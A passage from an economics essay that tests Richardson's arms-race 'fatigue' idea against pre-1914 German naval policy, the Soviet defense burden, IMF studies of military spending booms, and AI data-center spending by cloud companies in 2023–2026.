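In the winter of 1911–12, Germany shifted its priority from the navy to the army. It cut the number of capital ships it laid down each year from four to two, and passed large army laws in 1912 and 1913. *The Origins of German Seapower* (Weir 1982) also dates the shift in parliament's budget priorities to 1912. Part of the drop in shipbuilding was already scheduled, because the 1908 navy law had set the rate of four ships for only four years, but that does not explain why Tirpitz could not get the higher rate renewed.

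Shortage of money was one limit on Germany's naval buildup. Tirpitz hoped to speed up construction with a new bill in 1913, but he had to drop it because the chancellor and the treasury opposed it. His deputy, Eduard Capelle, wrote that even the existing program would require the "greatest restraint".

But an exhausted state doesn't increase its total military spending by 40 percent in a year, as Germany did in 1913. That £27 million increase accounts for more than half of the rise behind Richardson's last and highest point. Cost also hadn't stopped the German navy between 1908 and 1911, when it was ordering four expensive ships a year. The strategic situation changed in 1911. Germany's fleet had gained it little in the Agadir crisis, a confrontation with France over Morocco, and Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan. British resistance also mattered. *Britannia Victorious?* (Seligmann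 2024) summarizes reports from the British naval attaché in Berlin, who thought that Britain's evident resolve after 1912 had finally discredited the advocates of a larger German fleet. The attaché had an interest in believing this, but Capelle himself wrote in May 1914 that Britain's growing navy endangered the whole basis of German fleet policy.

A simpler possibility is that Germany was approaching its target. By 1914, London and Berlin were tacitly accepting a ratio of three British capital ships to two German, the ratio Tirpitz had wanted, according to the introduction to Part I of Mahnken and colleagues. If α is read as a speed of adjustment, his program would then have slowed down even if ships had been free. The numbers only partly support this. Bönker counts 45 modern British capital ships built or under construction when war broke out, against 26 German ones, and a ratio of three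 to two would have required 30 German ships.

The budget ceiling forced Germany to choose between its army and its navy, and it probably favored the army for strategic reasons. We could add a term −mz to the equation for German naval arms, where z is French and Russian land power and m is the naval spending that each unit of z displaces. If Germany could have raised enough money for both services, m would have been close to zero.

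Germany raised the ceiling in 1913, however, when it paid for that year's army law with a one-off wealth tax, which passed with Socialist votes. The threat from France and Russia raised the ceiling for the army, although British shipbuilding had earlier failed to raise it for the navy. Fear can therefore raise the ceiling, which Caspary's model rules out. Stevenson thinks that Germany and Austria-Hungary would have found further rounds politically very difficult to finance. Richardson's line does not reflect this difficulty. Extended to 1915, it would put the four countries' combined budget at about £600 million, more than twice the 1913 level.

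Financial strain did end a naval race between Argentina and Chile. Both bought their warships abroad, and by 1902 both were short of money, Chile especially, with a more expensive round of purchases ahead. Britain mediated an agreement that froze new orders for capital ships and reduced both fleets. Stevenson, in his introduction to Part I of *Arms Races in International Politics*, suggests that exhaustion may stop a race more easily when the rivals import their best weapons and have to pay in foreign currency. Germany built its own ships and paid its workers in marks, so it did not face a comparable external limit.

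An economic brake that acts mainly on one side can also be dangerous. Ferguson argues that German leaders risked war in 1914 because they believed they could not keep up with their continental rivals. He concludes that higher German military spending could have made war less likely, whereas Richardson feared that unchecked arms growth would lead to war. Stevenson is more cautious and treats the arms race as a necessary but not sufficient condition for the war. But he agrees that Germany's generals expected their position to worsen by 1917, when the French and Russian programs would have taken effect and Germany would have struggled to pay for a response.

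## The Soviet defense burden

Germany struggled to pay for its arms before 1914 with a defense burden of about 4 percent of output. By most Western estimates, the Soviet Union carried three or four times that burden for decades. The Soviet record gives only limited support to the claims that this burden slowed the economy and that it slowed the arming, and the first could be true without the second. If the burden did eventually bankrupt the Soviet Union, as a popular account of the Cold War holds, it would be the clearest known case of Richardson's fatigue.

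Soviet households paid for defense by consuming less. Harrison's *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (2003) explains that the state budget fixed what went to investment and the armed forces, and civilians consumed whatever remained. The spending produced military power and some civilian benefits. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* (1975) mentions conscripts who learned a trade, and military research that helped produce computers and jet airliners. None of this paid for further weapons, so the return ρ was close to zero.

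### How the CIA measured the burden

The published Soviet defense budget stayed between 17 and 18 billion rubles a year through the 1970s and equaled 2.8 percent of gross national product (GNP) in 1980. Harrison calls it "a transparent lie". Former officials later explained that the government had booked weapons purchases and military research under the civilian economy.

The CIA therefore ignored the budget and used intelligence to estimate how many tanks, ships and soldiers the Soviet Union had. It multiplied each number by what one would cost in dollars, then converted the total into rubles, using actual ruble prices where it had them. The estimate depended as much on the prices as on the counts. Soldiers and weapons were cheap in the Soviet Union relative to other goods, so the same defense effort in 1973 came to 7 percent of output when measured in rubles and 10 percent when measured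 in dollars.

In April 1975 the CIA put Soviet defense spending at 6 to 8 percent of GNP. Others in Washington thought this far too low, and a memo from the Department of Defense (1975) suggested 10 to 20 percent. Then a figure of 50 billion rubles for 1970, more than twice the CIA's estimate, reached the West through intelligence channels. The agency soon roughly doubled its figures, but maintained that it would have done so anyway because it was already revising its ruble prices. A later assessment, *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, gives a nearly constant 11 to 13 percent for 1967–77, depending on the definition of defense. Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, the outgoing head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, confirmed to Senator William Proxmire that the earlier estimates had been wrong and that the Soviet Union had been spending about 15 percent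 all along.

A change in prices does not change the number of weapons, so if the CIA's explanation is right, Soviet forces were no larger than it had thought but cost the country about twice as much. The table compares the agency's figures with the American burden.

| Period | Soviet Union, percent of GNP | United States, percent of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1950s | over 12 (1975 estimate) | 9 |
| 1973 | 6–8 before the revision, 11–13 after | 6 |
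| 1983 | 14 | 7 |
| Early to mid-1980s | 15–17 (1986 estimate, with the DIA) | 6.7 (in 1986) |

The Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one, so some observers had argued that an equal military effort must be twice as heavy a burden on it. The 1975 report rejected this reasoning because the argument valued Soviet defense in dollars, while the Soviet government spent rubles. The revision reached roughly the same ratio by a different method.

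Soviet evidence has not settled how large the burden was. For 1980, Harrison lists estimates of 15.2 percent from the CIA, 13.1 percent from the economist Dmitri Steinberg, up to 17.3 percent from the DIA, and 7.9 percent from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Figures that the Soviet government began to release in 1989, and that two former officials confirmed ten years later, also give 7.9 percent, about half the CIA's estimate. Subsidies explain much of the gap. Steinberg found that weapons for which the military paid 34.2 billion rubles in 1988 had really cost 78.9 billion. If the ratio of real cost to price was the same in 1980, and weapons made up the same share of the defense budget as in 1989, the official figure rises from 7.9 to about 12.6 percent.

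A much higher estimate comes from a photocopy of what appears to be a secret report of January 1981, which the economist Peter Wiles received unsolicited in 1991 or 1992. It puts defense spending in 1980 at 165.6 billion rubles, which Harrison converts to between 22 and 25 percent of GNP. Other major powers reached that level only around the Second World War. The amounts are suspiciously neat. Maintenance of the armed forces, for instance, takes exactly 40 percent of the five-year total. Harrison scored the document's authenticity at 21 out of 40, which he described as "about what one would get by tossing a coin".

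A range of 12 to 17 percent seems reasonable for the early 1980s, and the lower half is perhaps more likely if the released figures were accurate except for prices.

### Did the burden slow the economy?

Soviet growth fell from 5.2 percent a year in the 1960s to 2.0 percent in 1980–85, according to figures in Allen's *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (2001). Over roughly the same period, the CIA's estimate of the defense burden rose from 12 to 16 percent of output. Allen considers this increase too small to have slowed growth much by reducing investment. If every extra ruble had gone into investment instead, the investment rate would have been 40 percent of output, not 36. With capital growing at 6.3 percent a year, depreciating at 3 percent and having an output elasticity of 0.3, that would have added about 0.3 percentage points to growth at first, or a tenth of the slowdown.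 Harrison notes that even this effect should fade as the economy adjusts, and that arms paid for out of consumption need not reduce growth at all.

The arms race may have hurt the Soviet economy more by diverting engineers from civilian work than by diverting money. The CIA estimated that about 90 percent of Soviet integrated circuits went to defense in 1970. Allen cites evidence that the number of new civilian technologies brought into use each year fell between the 1960s and 1985, while military technology largely escaped the decline. Even the gas industry, a top civilian priority, had to import nearly all of the 21,000 kilometers of large pipe for six new pipelines. Its most successful large compressor was a converted jet engine from the aviation ministry. Productivity growth dropped from 1.5 percent a year in the 1960s to minus 0.5 percent in the early 1980s. If the arms race caused all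 of that drop, it accounts for 2 points of the 3.2-point slowdown in economic growth.

That is a big assumption, and Allen himself puts more of the blame on bad investment, such as spending on worn-out factories and Siberian mines. Steel plants had 55 percent more capital in 1985 than in 1975 but produced only 10 percent more.

Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for investment and education. They concluded that defense spending "modestly contributed" to this record, and the 1994 working paper version calls the evidence for this tentative. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, describes Easterly and Fischer's military spending regression as "not very significant". Simon, in *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, reads Easterly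 and Fischer as saying that the defense burden cannot plausibly explain such an extreme record.

Easterly and Fischer's main explanation was that Soviet factories could not easily replace workers with machines, so each additional machine added less output than the last. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is about 1 in many market economies. They put it at 0.37 for the Soviet Union, with productivity growing at a steady 1.1 percent a year. Those estimates leave no productivity slump to attribute to the military.

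But Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in how Easterly and Fischer had modeled technical progress. Saul reports that after the correction the elasticity is 0.75, with a wide margin of error, and technical progress falls from 2.9 percent a year in the 1950s to minus 0.14 percent in the 1980s. Easterly and Fischer (2008) accepted the criticism in their *Reply to Brendan Beare* and still found a low elasticity in a modified model, though productivity growth declines strongly in that model too. Allen's argument about engineers could therefore be right after all, but no one has measured how much of the decline it explains.

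### Did the burden slow the arming?

For most of the Cold War, the cost of defense apparently did not restrain Soviet military spending. The CIA reported in 1975 that Soviet leaders had not acted as though costs were a major factor in their military decisions, and had funded defense well even when growth lagged. The military budget had risen for two decades while the economy slowed, which Becker (1981), in *The Burden of Soviet Defense*, attributed more to the leaders' priorities than to threats from abroad.

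Growth in Soviet defense spending did slow in the mid-1970s, although the CIA took years to recognize it. Its *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) still put growth at 4 to 5 percent a year. By 1986 the CIA and DIA had dated the slowdown to 1974, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. Total spending had since grown by about 2 percent a year, and weapons purchases by only about 1 percent between 1975 and 1981.

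The two agencies also reported that the burden rose from 12–14 percent of GNP in the early 1970s to 15–17 percent in the early 1980s because military spending had outgrown the economy. But by their own figures, output grew by 2.0 to 2.6 percent a year after 1975 and military spending by 2 percent, so the military share could not have risen in real terms. The increase must come mainly from prices, either because weapons became relatively more expensive or because the agencies changed the base year. A separate CIA estimate, for 1983, shows the share roughly constant since 1965.

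The slowdown has several possible explanations. *Gorbachev's Economy* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1988) summarized CIA analyses that attributed the leveling off of weapons purchases to the weak economy. Robert Gates, the agency's deputy director, suggested instead that Soviet leaders "may have viewed the external threat as manageable" and thought they were already buying enough. In Richardson's equation, the first explanation corresponds to exhaustion and the second to a government nearing its target.

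Military spending may also have slowed without anyone deciding that it should. If planners gave defense a roughly fixed share of output, military spending would slow whenever the economy did. This amounts to a budget ceiling that rises with output, and it doesn't require fatigue. This explanation fits the totals quite well, since military spending and output grew at similar rates both before and after 1975. It doesn't explain why weapons purchases slowed more than the rest of the budget, which Gates's explanation seems to account for better.

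Lasting cuts came only under Mikhail Gorbachev. *The Embattled Soviet Economy* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1989) reports that spending was still rising by 3 percent in 1988, when Gorbachev announced a 14.2 percent cut and a shift of some defense production to consumer goods. The cut would free 2.3 percent of GNP if defense took up 16 percent of it, or 1.3 percent if defense took up the 9 percent that Gorbachev publicly admitted.

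### Did American rearmament cause the collapse?

Before the Soviet collapse, William Lee, a former CIA employee who became one of the agency's fiercest critics, argued that the Soviet economy had already reached the limit of what it could mobilize. Because the American economy had not, he held that arms control would rescue the Soviet Union, while an unrestrained race would favor the United States. After 1991, admirers of Ronald Reagan argued that the American build-up of the 1980s had forced Moscow to spend more than it could afford.

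Harrison explains the mechanism using a model by Murray Wolfson. The Soviet Union needed some minimum of investment to replace worn-out capital, some minimum of consumption to keep its people loyal and working, and enough arms to deter the United States. American military spending determined how many arms were enough. If that spending rose faster than Soviet output, the three minimums would eventually add up to more than the country could produce, and it would have to fall short on one of them.

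The spending record does not support this account of exhaustion. The blog Nintil calculates that American military spending rose by 62.5 percent from its low point to its peak, while Soviet spending rose by 12 percent. Even that rise may not have been a response to American spending, because six years of growth at the existing rate of 2 percent would produce the same increase. In the CIA's dollar comparisons, Soviet military costs exceeded American ones by 50 percent in 1976 but by only about 15 percent in 1983, as American spending accelerated and Soviet spending did not. In Richardson's terms, the reaction coefficient k was close to zero in these years, so the American buildup could not have bankrupted the Soviet Union by provoking it to spend more.

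Harrison has two further objections. The minimums in the model are rarely sharp in practice. Germany tripled its war production between 1941 and 1944 while Allied bombers attacked its cities and its civilians faced shortages. The order of events also doesn't fit the model. Gorbachev let military spending fall below its minimum first, to leave more for investment and consumption, and the economy still began to collapse in 1990.

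A weaker version of the argument that the United States spent the Soviet Union into collapse is still plausible. Reagan's build-up may have persuaded Gorbachev that future competition would cost too much, which would have influenced the decision to cut defense without appearing in Soviet budgets. The long rivalry, most of it before Reagan, may also have left civilian industry short of engineers.

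### Thirty years without a lasting cut

The Soviet defense burden was probably above 12 percent of output in the mid-1950s, and spending did not peak until 1988 or 1989. A burden that large therefore led to no lasting cut for more than thirty years. The government reduced its military allocations in 1963, but two former officials whom Harrison quotes describe this as a gesture of good will, and spending later rose again. The Soviet people who went without because of this spending had no power to block it. Germany's economic brake had begun to act at a third of the Soviet burden, because its parliament, states and treasury could all refuse money.

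The CIA's 1975 report distinguishes the objective burden, which is the resources that defense takes, from the subjective burden, which is how much the leaders mind. We can write this as α = wb, where b is the cost of each unit of arms and w is the weight that decision makers give that cost. For most of that time b was large but w was small, so α was small too. Secrecy helped to keep w low, because leaders who do not know what defense costs are unlikely to tire of paying for it. Gorbachev recalled that only two or three people had access to data on the military industries, and that even Politburo members could not see it.

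This differs from the fixed lag that Faria and Martynyuk study, which makes arms levels oscillate. Soviet spending kept rising, apart from brief reductions, until a new leader decided to cut it. Slow growth was surely one of his reasons, but the size of the burden did not determine when he made the decision. α also may not have been the coefficient that changed. Gorbachev's "new thinking" lowered the level of arms the Soviet Union considered necessary for deterrence, and we could equally well represent that change as a smaller k or a less hostile g.

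In 1985, an analyst who fitted Richardson's equation to three decades of Soviet budgets would have found little sign of fatigue and had no reason to expect a 14 percent cut four years later.

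## Defense build-ups since 1946 and what they cost economies

Soviet households could not refuse to pay for arms. Most governments depend on lenders, taxpayers or voters who can refuse, so fatigue is more likely to appear in a wider sample of countries. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) covers 215 surges in military spending across 164 countries since 1946. The surges strained public finances, most of all in wartime, while output rose after the peacetime ones. These findings do not show whether the strain made governments arm less, and most research on military spending does not examine this.

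### Who paid for the booms

The IMF defines a defense spending boom as a period in which the two-year moving average of a country's defense burden rises by at least 1 percentage point of GDP. The boom lasts until the burden falls. The average boom raises the burden by 2.7 percentage points of GDP and lasts nearly three years. *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver, 2026) compares this increase with what NATO members must add to reach their target of 5 percent of GDP by 2035. Three years after a boom begins, real military spending is about 60 percent higher.

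A boom counts as wartime if it closely follows fighting on the country's own territory, or if such fighting breaks out within three years. The Korean and Vietnam wars were fought abroad, so the American booms that began in 1949 and 1965 count as peacetime. The table combines the IMF's main results with counts from its technical annex (Balima, Bebee and colleagues, 2026, in *Defense Spending*).

| | Wartime | Peacetime |
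|---|---|---|
| Number of booms | 99 | 116 |
| Average size, points of GDP | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Average length, years | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Public debt after three years | up 14 points of GDP | no average increase |
| Real social spending after three years | lower | no average decrease |
| Burden back at its old level within ten years | 48 booms | 55 booms |

Governments usually borrowed first. On average, deficits widened by 1.1 percentage points of GDP in the first year and by about 2 points by the third. Extra revenue contributed only 0.2 points in the first year but 1.2 points in all, and cuts to other spending came later still. Borrowing was the main source of money in 39 percent of booms, revenue in 35 percent and spending cuts in 26 percent. Governments paid for temporary booms entirely by borrowing in the first three years, whereas revenue covered about half the cost of lasting ones.

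A government's ability to borrow affects who pays for a build-up. In *How governments finance and defund military spending*, Bolouri, Lohse and Qari (2026) estimate that across 167 countries, governments borrow 62 percent of the cost of an increase in military spending, raise 20 percent in taxes and take 18 percent from civilian spending. Governments with little debt borrow 75 percent, while those with heavy debt borrow about 41 percent and pass more of the cost directly to taxpayers and users of public services. If fatigue exists, it should be strongest in these indebted countries.

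### What came back

After a peacetime boom in military spending, real GDP was more than 3 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, with most of the gain appearing after about two years. Consumer prices rose by almost 3.6 percent relative to countries without a boom, but the effect faded. Private consumption rose by roughly 3 percent, so the extra military spending apparently did not come at the expense of households' consumption.

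Public debt rose by about 7 percentage points of GDP across all defense booms, and wartime booms account for the increase. Social spending did not clearly fall in the full sample, but it did fall in wartime and when governments paid for arms mainly by cutting other spending. In the booms funded mainly by cuts, civilian spending fell by more than 20 percent in real terms within three years, and social spending alone fell by about 1 percentage point of GDP.

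Economists measure the effect of military spending on output with a multiplier, the extra output that follows each extra dollar of spending. The IMF's preferred estimates are close to 1. If the multiplier is 1, output grows by as much as the government buys, and the civilian economy stays the same size overall. *Guns and Growth* (Ilzetzki, 2025) quotes a multiplier of two-thirds from research on the United States, which means that private consumption and investment fall by a dollar for every three dollars of extra military spending.

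Higher output also raises tax revenue. If the government takes 30 percent of income in tax and the multiplier is 1, it recovers 30 cents of each dollar it spends. Recovering the whole dollar would require a multiplier of 3.3, and Ilzetzki notes that few estimates are large enough for a build-up to pay for itself. Unlike ρ, this return arrives only once, when the government spends the money. It works like a 30 percent discount on arms, which weakens fatigue but cannot reverse it. Only a government can collect this return. AI investment may raise GDP too, but a company that builds a data center has to earn its money back from customers.

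### How far to trust the estimates

The IMF measures the change in output, debt or prices from the year before a boom begins to as much as five years afterward, and compares it with the change in countries and years without a boom. It adjusts for lasting differences between countries and for shocks that hit all of them in the same year. The main difficulty is that booms do not happen at random. Governments buy more arms when revenue is rising, which can make the estimated effect on growth too high, and when war is near, which can make it too low.

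The IMF's output estimates therefore exclude wartime booms, fragile states and developing countries that export commodities. For a stricter test, Balima and colleagues used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to classify the cause of each of the 116 peacetime booms. They checked the answers by hand and kept 59 booms that foreign threats or alliances seemed to explain. The selected US booms begin in 1949, 1965 and 1980, which matches earlier work by historians of fiscal policy. But GPT-5's training data probably also covers what happened to the economy after each boom, and this hindsight could affect its answers.

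Estimated from these 59 booms, the multiplier is between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on the number of years counted. For NATO members since the Cold War, it is between 0.5 and 1.2, and none of the NATO estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. A multiplier near 1 is a reasonable central guess, but the data are also consistent with a considerable loss or gain for the civilian economy.

The debt result depends on the definition of a boom. Using a definition based on the growth rate of the defense burden, Balima and colleagues found 329 booms, which lasted almost six years on average. Under that definition, debt did not rise on average, because a rise in wartime offset a fall in peacetime. Any definition based on a share of GDP is also vulnerable to collapses in output, which can raise the share. If a country spends 5 percent of GDP on defense and loses a fifth of its output in a war,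 the share rises to 6.25 percent even if defense spending stays the same.

The IMF also reports that the gain in output comes from booms that lead to a permanent increase in the burden. This may be because firms invest more when they expect orders to continue. But the IMF classifies a boom as permanent by looking at the following ten years, and a government can more easily keep spending if its economy happens to do well, so growth may explain why the increase lasted.

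### Fifty years of argument about growth

The dispute over guns versus butter is older than the research on multipliers. In 1973 the economist Emile Benoit reported that developing countries with heavier defense burdens had grown faster. Critics replied that a correlation across such different countries proved little, and that his statistics were flawed. *Military expenditure and economic growth* (Dunne and Tian, 2013) reports that when Peter Frederiksen and Robert Looney divided his sample, the link was positive among countries with ample resources and negative among those without. This suggests that some of Benoit's countries could afford more arms because they were doing well.

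A defense build-up could plausibly help or hurt the rest of the economy. Military orders can employ idle workers and factories, armies train people who later take civilian jobs, and a secure country attracts investment. Civilian industry can also use the results of military research. Ilzetzki estimates that a temporary military increase of 1 percent of GDP could raise long-run productivity by a quarter of a percent, through research and practice in production. But arms production competes with civilian industry for engineers and capital, and government borrowing can make it harder for private firms to get loans.

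The IMF looked for this crowding out in the accounts of 4.6 million firms in 41 countries. A firm that can borrow easily can invest without waiting for its own cash, so a close link between cash flow and investment suggests that credit is tight. Outside booms, an extra dollar of cash flow went with 2.1 cents of extra investment. The figure fell to 1.3 cents in booms without rising public debt and rose to 2.7 cents in booms with it. The IMF interprets this 0.6-cent rise as crowding out, but it is smaller than the standard error of 0.7. The evidence that booms ease credit when public debt is stable is much stronger.

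Dunne and Tian counted the results of 168 studies. Of the 96 that compared countries, 44 percent found that military spending harmed growth, 20 percent found that it helped, and 36 percent were unclear. Case studies of one or a few countries were more evenly divided, with 31 percent finding harm and about 25 percent finding a benefit, but 63 percent of them covered just five countries. Those five include two pairs of rivals: Greece and Turkey, and India and Pakistan. Among the cross-country studies, 53 percent of those that relied more on post-Cold War data found harm, compared with 38 percent of the others.

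Counting studies gives weak ones the same weight as strong ones. Meta-analyses, which average the estimates themselves, should do better, but they disagree about whether the effect on growth is positive or negative. Alptekin and Levine (2012), in *Military Expenditure and Economic Growth*, combined 169 estimates from 32 studies and found a very small positive effect. Simpartl (2024), in *Military Expenditure and Economic Growth*, combined 405 estimates from 67 studies and found a negative one. The two averages are 0.056 and −0.072, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no association. Squaring them shows that military spending accounts for about half a percent or less of the variation in growth that other factors leave unexplained. Ilzetzki cites a third meta-analysis, from 2019, that found no relationship.

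Simpartl attributes the change of sign mainly to newer studies, whose average is −0.147. Estimates that use data from the 1990s also tend to be more negative, perhaps because many countries disarmed in that decade. Dunne and Tian similarly attributed the earlier positive result to its reliance on data from 1960 to 1990 and on an incomplete selection of studies.

Dunne and Tian (2016), in *Military expenditure and economic growth, 1960–2014*, applied one model to 97 countries and found a negative effect on growth both before and after 1988, with a larger long-run effect in the earlier period. The choice of studies and methods therefore seems to matter more than the end of the Cold War. Simpartl, for example, excluded 143 papers that used causality tests and similar techniques, and 21 that used a particular growth model.

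The size of Dunne and Tian's effect is also hard to believe. Their long-run coefficient for the whole period implies that doubling the defense burden, say from 2 to 4 percent of output, eventually makes a country about 30 percent poorer. That figure probably reflects other problems of heavily armed countries, including the threats they face. Ilzetzki also points out an arithmetical bias. For a given amount of military spending, slower growth means a higher burden, so the two tend to appear together even if the spending does not slow growth.

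The IMF's positive results and Dunne and Tian's negative ones can both be right, because extra demand can raise output for a few years while the loss of capital and engineers lowers it over decades. A small long-run loss of output seems more likely than a gain, but the evidence for either is weak.

### A cost is not yet a brake

Even a precise estimate of the harm to growth would not give a value for α, because it would leave out w, the weight that decision makers give to the cost. Slower growth acts as a brake only if it leads a government to arm less than it otherwise would.

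Some of this could happen automatically. If a government always spends the same share of output on arms and a boom leaves the economy 3 percent smaller, it buys 3 percent fewer arms. That reverses less than a tenth of the 60 percent increase in an average boom. If the boom instead makes the economy 3 percent larger, as the peacetime estimates suggest, the government buys 3 percent more. Both effects are small, so a strong brake would have to come from people deciding that the cost is too high.

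Decision makers can continue a build-up despite knowing its cost. Poland increased its defense spending from 2.2 percent of GDP in 2021 to an estimated 4.5 percent in 2025. Scroll.in reported that the country's finance minister admitted a 5 percent target "is a lot" but justified it by the threat from Russia. The IMF warns that cuts to social spending could cause discontent and unrest. This is a plausible way for cost to limit a build-up, but the IMF does not test whether unrest has ended any of the 215 booms.

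The annex contains some indirect evidence. Since the Cold War, countries have spent less on defense in the year after a recession, but this effect is no longer statistically significant once the regression includes government revenue, growth and conflict, while revenue remains a strong predictor. This looks more like a budget ceiling that moves with income than fatigue that builds up with the stock of arms. Once the sample excludes fragile states and commodity exporters, armed conflict predicts the start of a boom in defense spending, but growth, revenue and recessions do not.

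The United States seems to have had even more freedom. *The Fiscal Legacy of War* (Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano, 2025) finds that when American military spending rose in postwar downturns, transfers to households rose too, usually with borrowed money.

### How booms end

Build-ups last less than three years on average, with most of the extra spending in the first year and nearly all of it within three. This might mean that governments tire quickly, but we would also expect it of a government moving toward a new target. If α is read as the speed of adjustment, a government that closes the gap at a rate of 1 a year has closed 63 percent of it after one year and 95 percent after three, whatever arms cost.

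In 103 of the 215 booms, defense spending returned to its starting share of GDP within ten years. Wartime booms reversed about as often as peacetime ones, at 48 percent against 47. If cost drove the reversals, they should be more common after wartime booms, which add far more debt, and the end of a war should also make disarmament easier. The booms that lasted were larger than those that reversed, at 3.0 points of GDP against 2.3, whereas fatigue should make the largest booms the most likely to reverse. Larger threats may explain both the size and the persistence, so these figures do not rule out a fatigue effect, but they show no sign of a strong one.

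Even the count of 103 reversals overstates how often governments disarmed, because a country's burden can fall without any cut in military spending. If the burden rises from 6 to 8.3 percent of GDP and military spending then stays flat, economic growth of a little over 4 percent a year will return the burden to 6 percent in eight years.

In some cases money did hold a government back. *How to finance Europe's military buildup* (Marzian and Trebesch, 2025) describes how Britain put off large-scale rearmament in the 1930s to balance its budget, and was poorly prepared when Germany attacked. Britain was also trying to appease Germany, so here too a shortage of money is hard to separate from a choice of strategy.

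More often, governments raised taxes for a build-up and kept them higher afterward. In *Guns and butter*, Marzian and Trebesch (2025) study 114 military booms in 20 countries between 1870 and 2022 and find little evidence of cuts to social spending. Taxes rose instead, and stayed higher for 15 years or more after the boom ended. The build-up therefore raised the budget ceiling, much as the wealth tax of 1913 did in Germany. Civilian programs then absorb some of the added budget. Bolouri and colleagues find that when military spending falls by 10 points, civilian spending rises by 5, but when military spending later rises by the same amount, civilian spending falls by less than 2. A government that rearms may therefore still have to borrow, even with a larger tax base than before.

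## Cloud companies' spending on data centers, 2023 to 2026

The largest cloud companies paid for most of their AI build-up out of their own earnings, at least until 2026, whereas governments usually borrow at the start of a military build-up. The companies' earnings came largely from online shoppers, advertisers and buyers of office software, most of whom were paying for something other than AI. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and projects more than $800 billion for 2026. All of these companies rent computing power to other businesses except Meta, which mostly uses its data centers for its own services, such as Facebook and Instagram.

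In 2026, cloud companies' spending on data centers overtook the cash their businesses brought in. A budget ceiling set by their own earnings should have stopped the growth in spending at about that point, and the fatigue described in arms race models should have slowed it well before then.

### Epoch AI's crossover

Epoch AI took the five companies' quarterly operating cash flow and cash capex from their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, summed each measure across the companies, and fitted an exponential curve to each total. The data run from the second quarter of 2023, just after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. The curves give the growth rates mentioned earlier, 70 percent for capex and 23 percent for operating cash flow, and cross around the third quarter of 2026.

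These growth rates imply that the coverage ratio, here operating cash flow divided by cash capex, was falling by about 28 percent a year. Working back from a ratio of 1 in the third quarter of 2026 gives about 1.4 a year earlier and 2.6 in the third quarter of 2023.

The crossing date is approximate. Starting the cash flow curve at different points moves the date between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, and adjusting for the seasons delays it by about a quarter, since Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year. Epoch AI presents the curves as simple extrapolations, which leave out any effect of the new data centers on future cash flow. That effect is the return ρ, and a large enough ρ would bend the cash flow curve upward.

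### The third quarter of 2026

Company results for that quarter show that the crossover happened when expected. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts over $210 billion of capex at the four largest companies, 84 percent more than a year earlier. That total includes finance leases at Amazon and Microsoft. Cash capex alone was about $202 billion.

The table gives cash figures in billions of dollars. Free cash flow comes from 王's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese survey of the results. Capex comes from 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* for Amazon; 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) for Microsoft; Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026) for Alphabet; and Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) for Meta. Operating cash flow is the sum of free cash flow and capex.

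| Company | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 | 0.56 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 0.82 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 0.94 |
| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 | 1.47 |
| All four | 175.5 | 201.6 | −26.1 | 0.87 |

Including Oracle would probably lower the total. The Next Web reports that Oracle's capex reached 174 percent of operating cash flow in fiscal 2026, a coverage ratio of 0.57, down from about 2.1 four years earlier.

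Coverage also fell quickly at the other companies. It was about 1.8 at Alphabet in 2025 and about 1.5 at Meta in the third quarter of that year. At Amazon it fell from 1.49 in 2024 to 1.09 in 2025. Seasonal swings exaggerate Amazon's shortfall in a single quarter, but Amazon (2026) reports operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, which puts coverage at 0.80 for the full twelve months.

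Epoch AI's trends were less accurate for individual companies. They projected that free cash flow would turn negative in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta, but Alphabet's was already negative in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta's turned negative a year earlier than projected. One-off items explain some of the difference. Alphabet paid a European Union fine of $5.2 billion during the third quarter and put $3.2 billion into inventory, which includes the AI chips it has begun to sell. Without those two items, its free cash flow that quarter would have been close to zero. Meta's capex includes principal payments on finance leases, which Epoch AI leaves out, so its deficit would be smaller under Epoch AI's definition.

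Microsoft's surplus was also somewhat inflated because suppliers delivered some computing capacity late. If its capex had matched analysts' forecasts, the surplus would have been about $12 billion. Over a full year, the four companies still had combined free cash flow of $62 billion, according to Fitzgerald, down from $209 billion a year before. The rating agency S&P expects the four companies plus Oracle and SpaceX, as a group, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

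### What the data centers bring in

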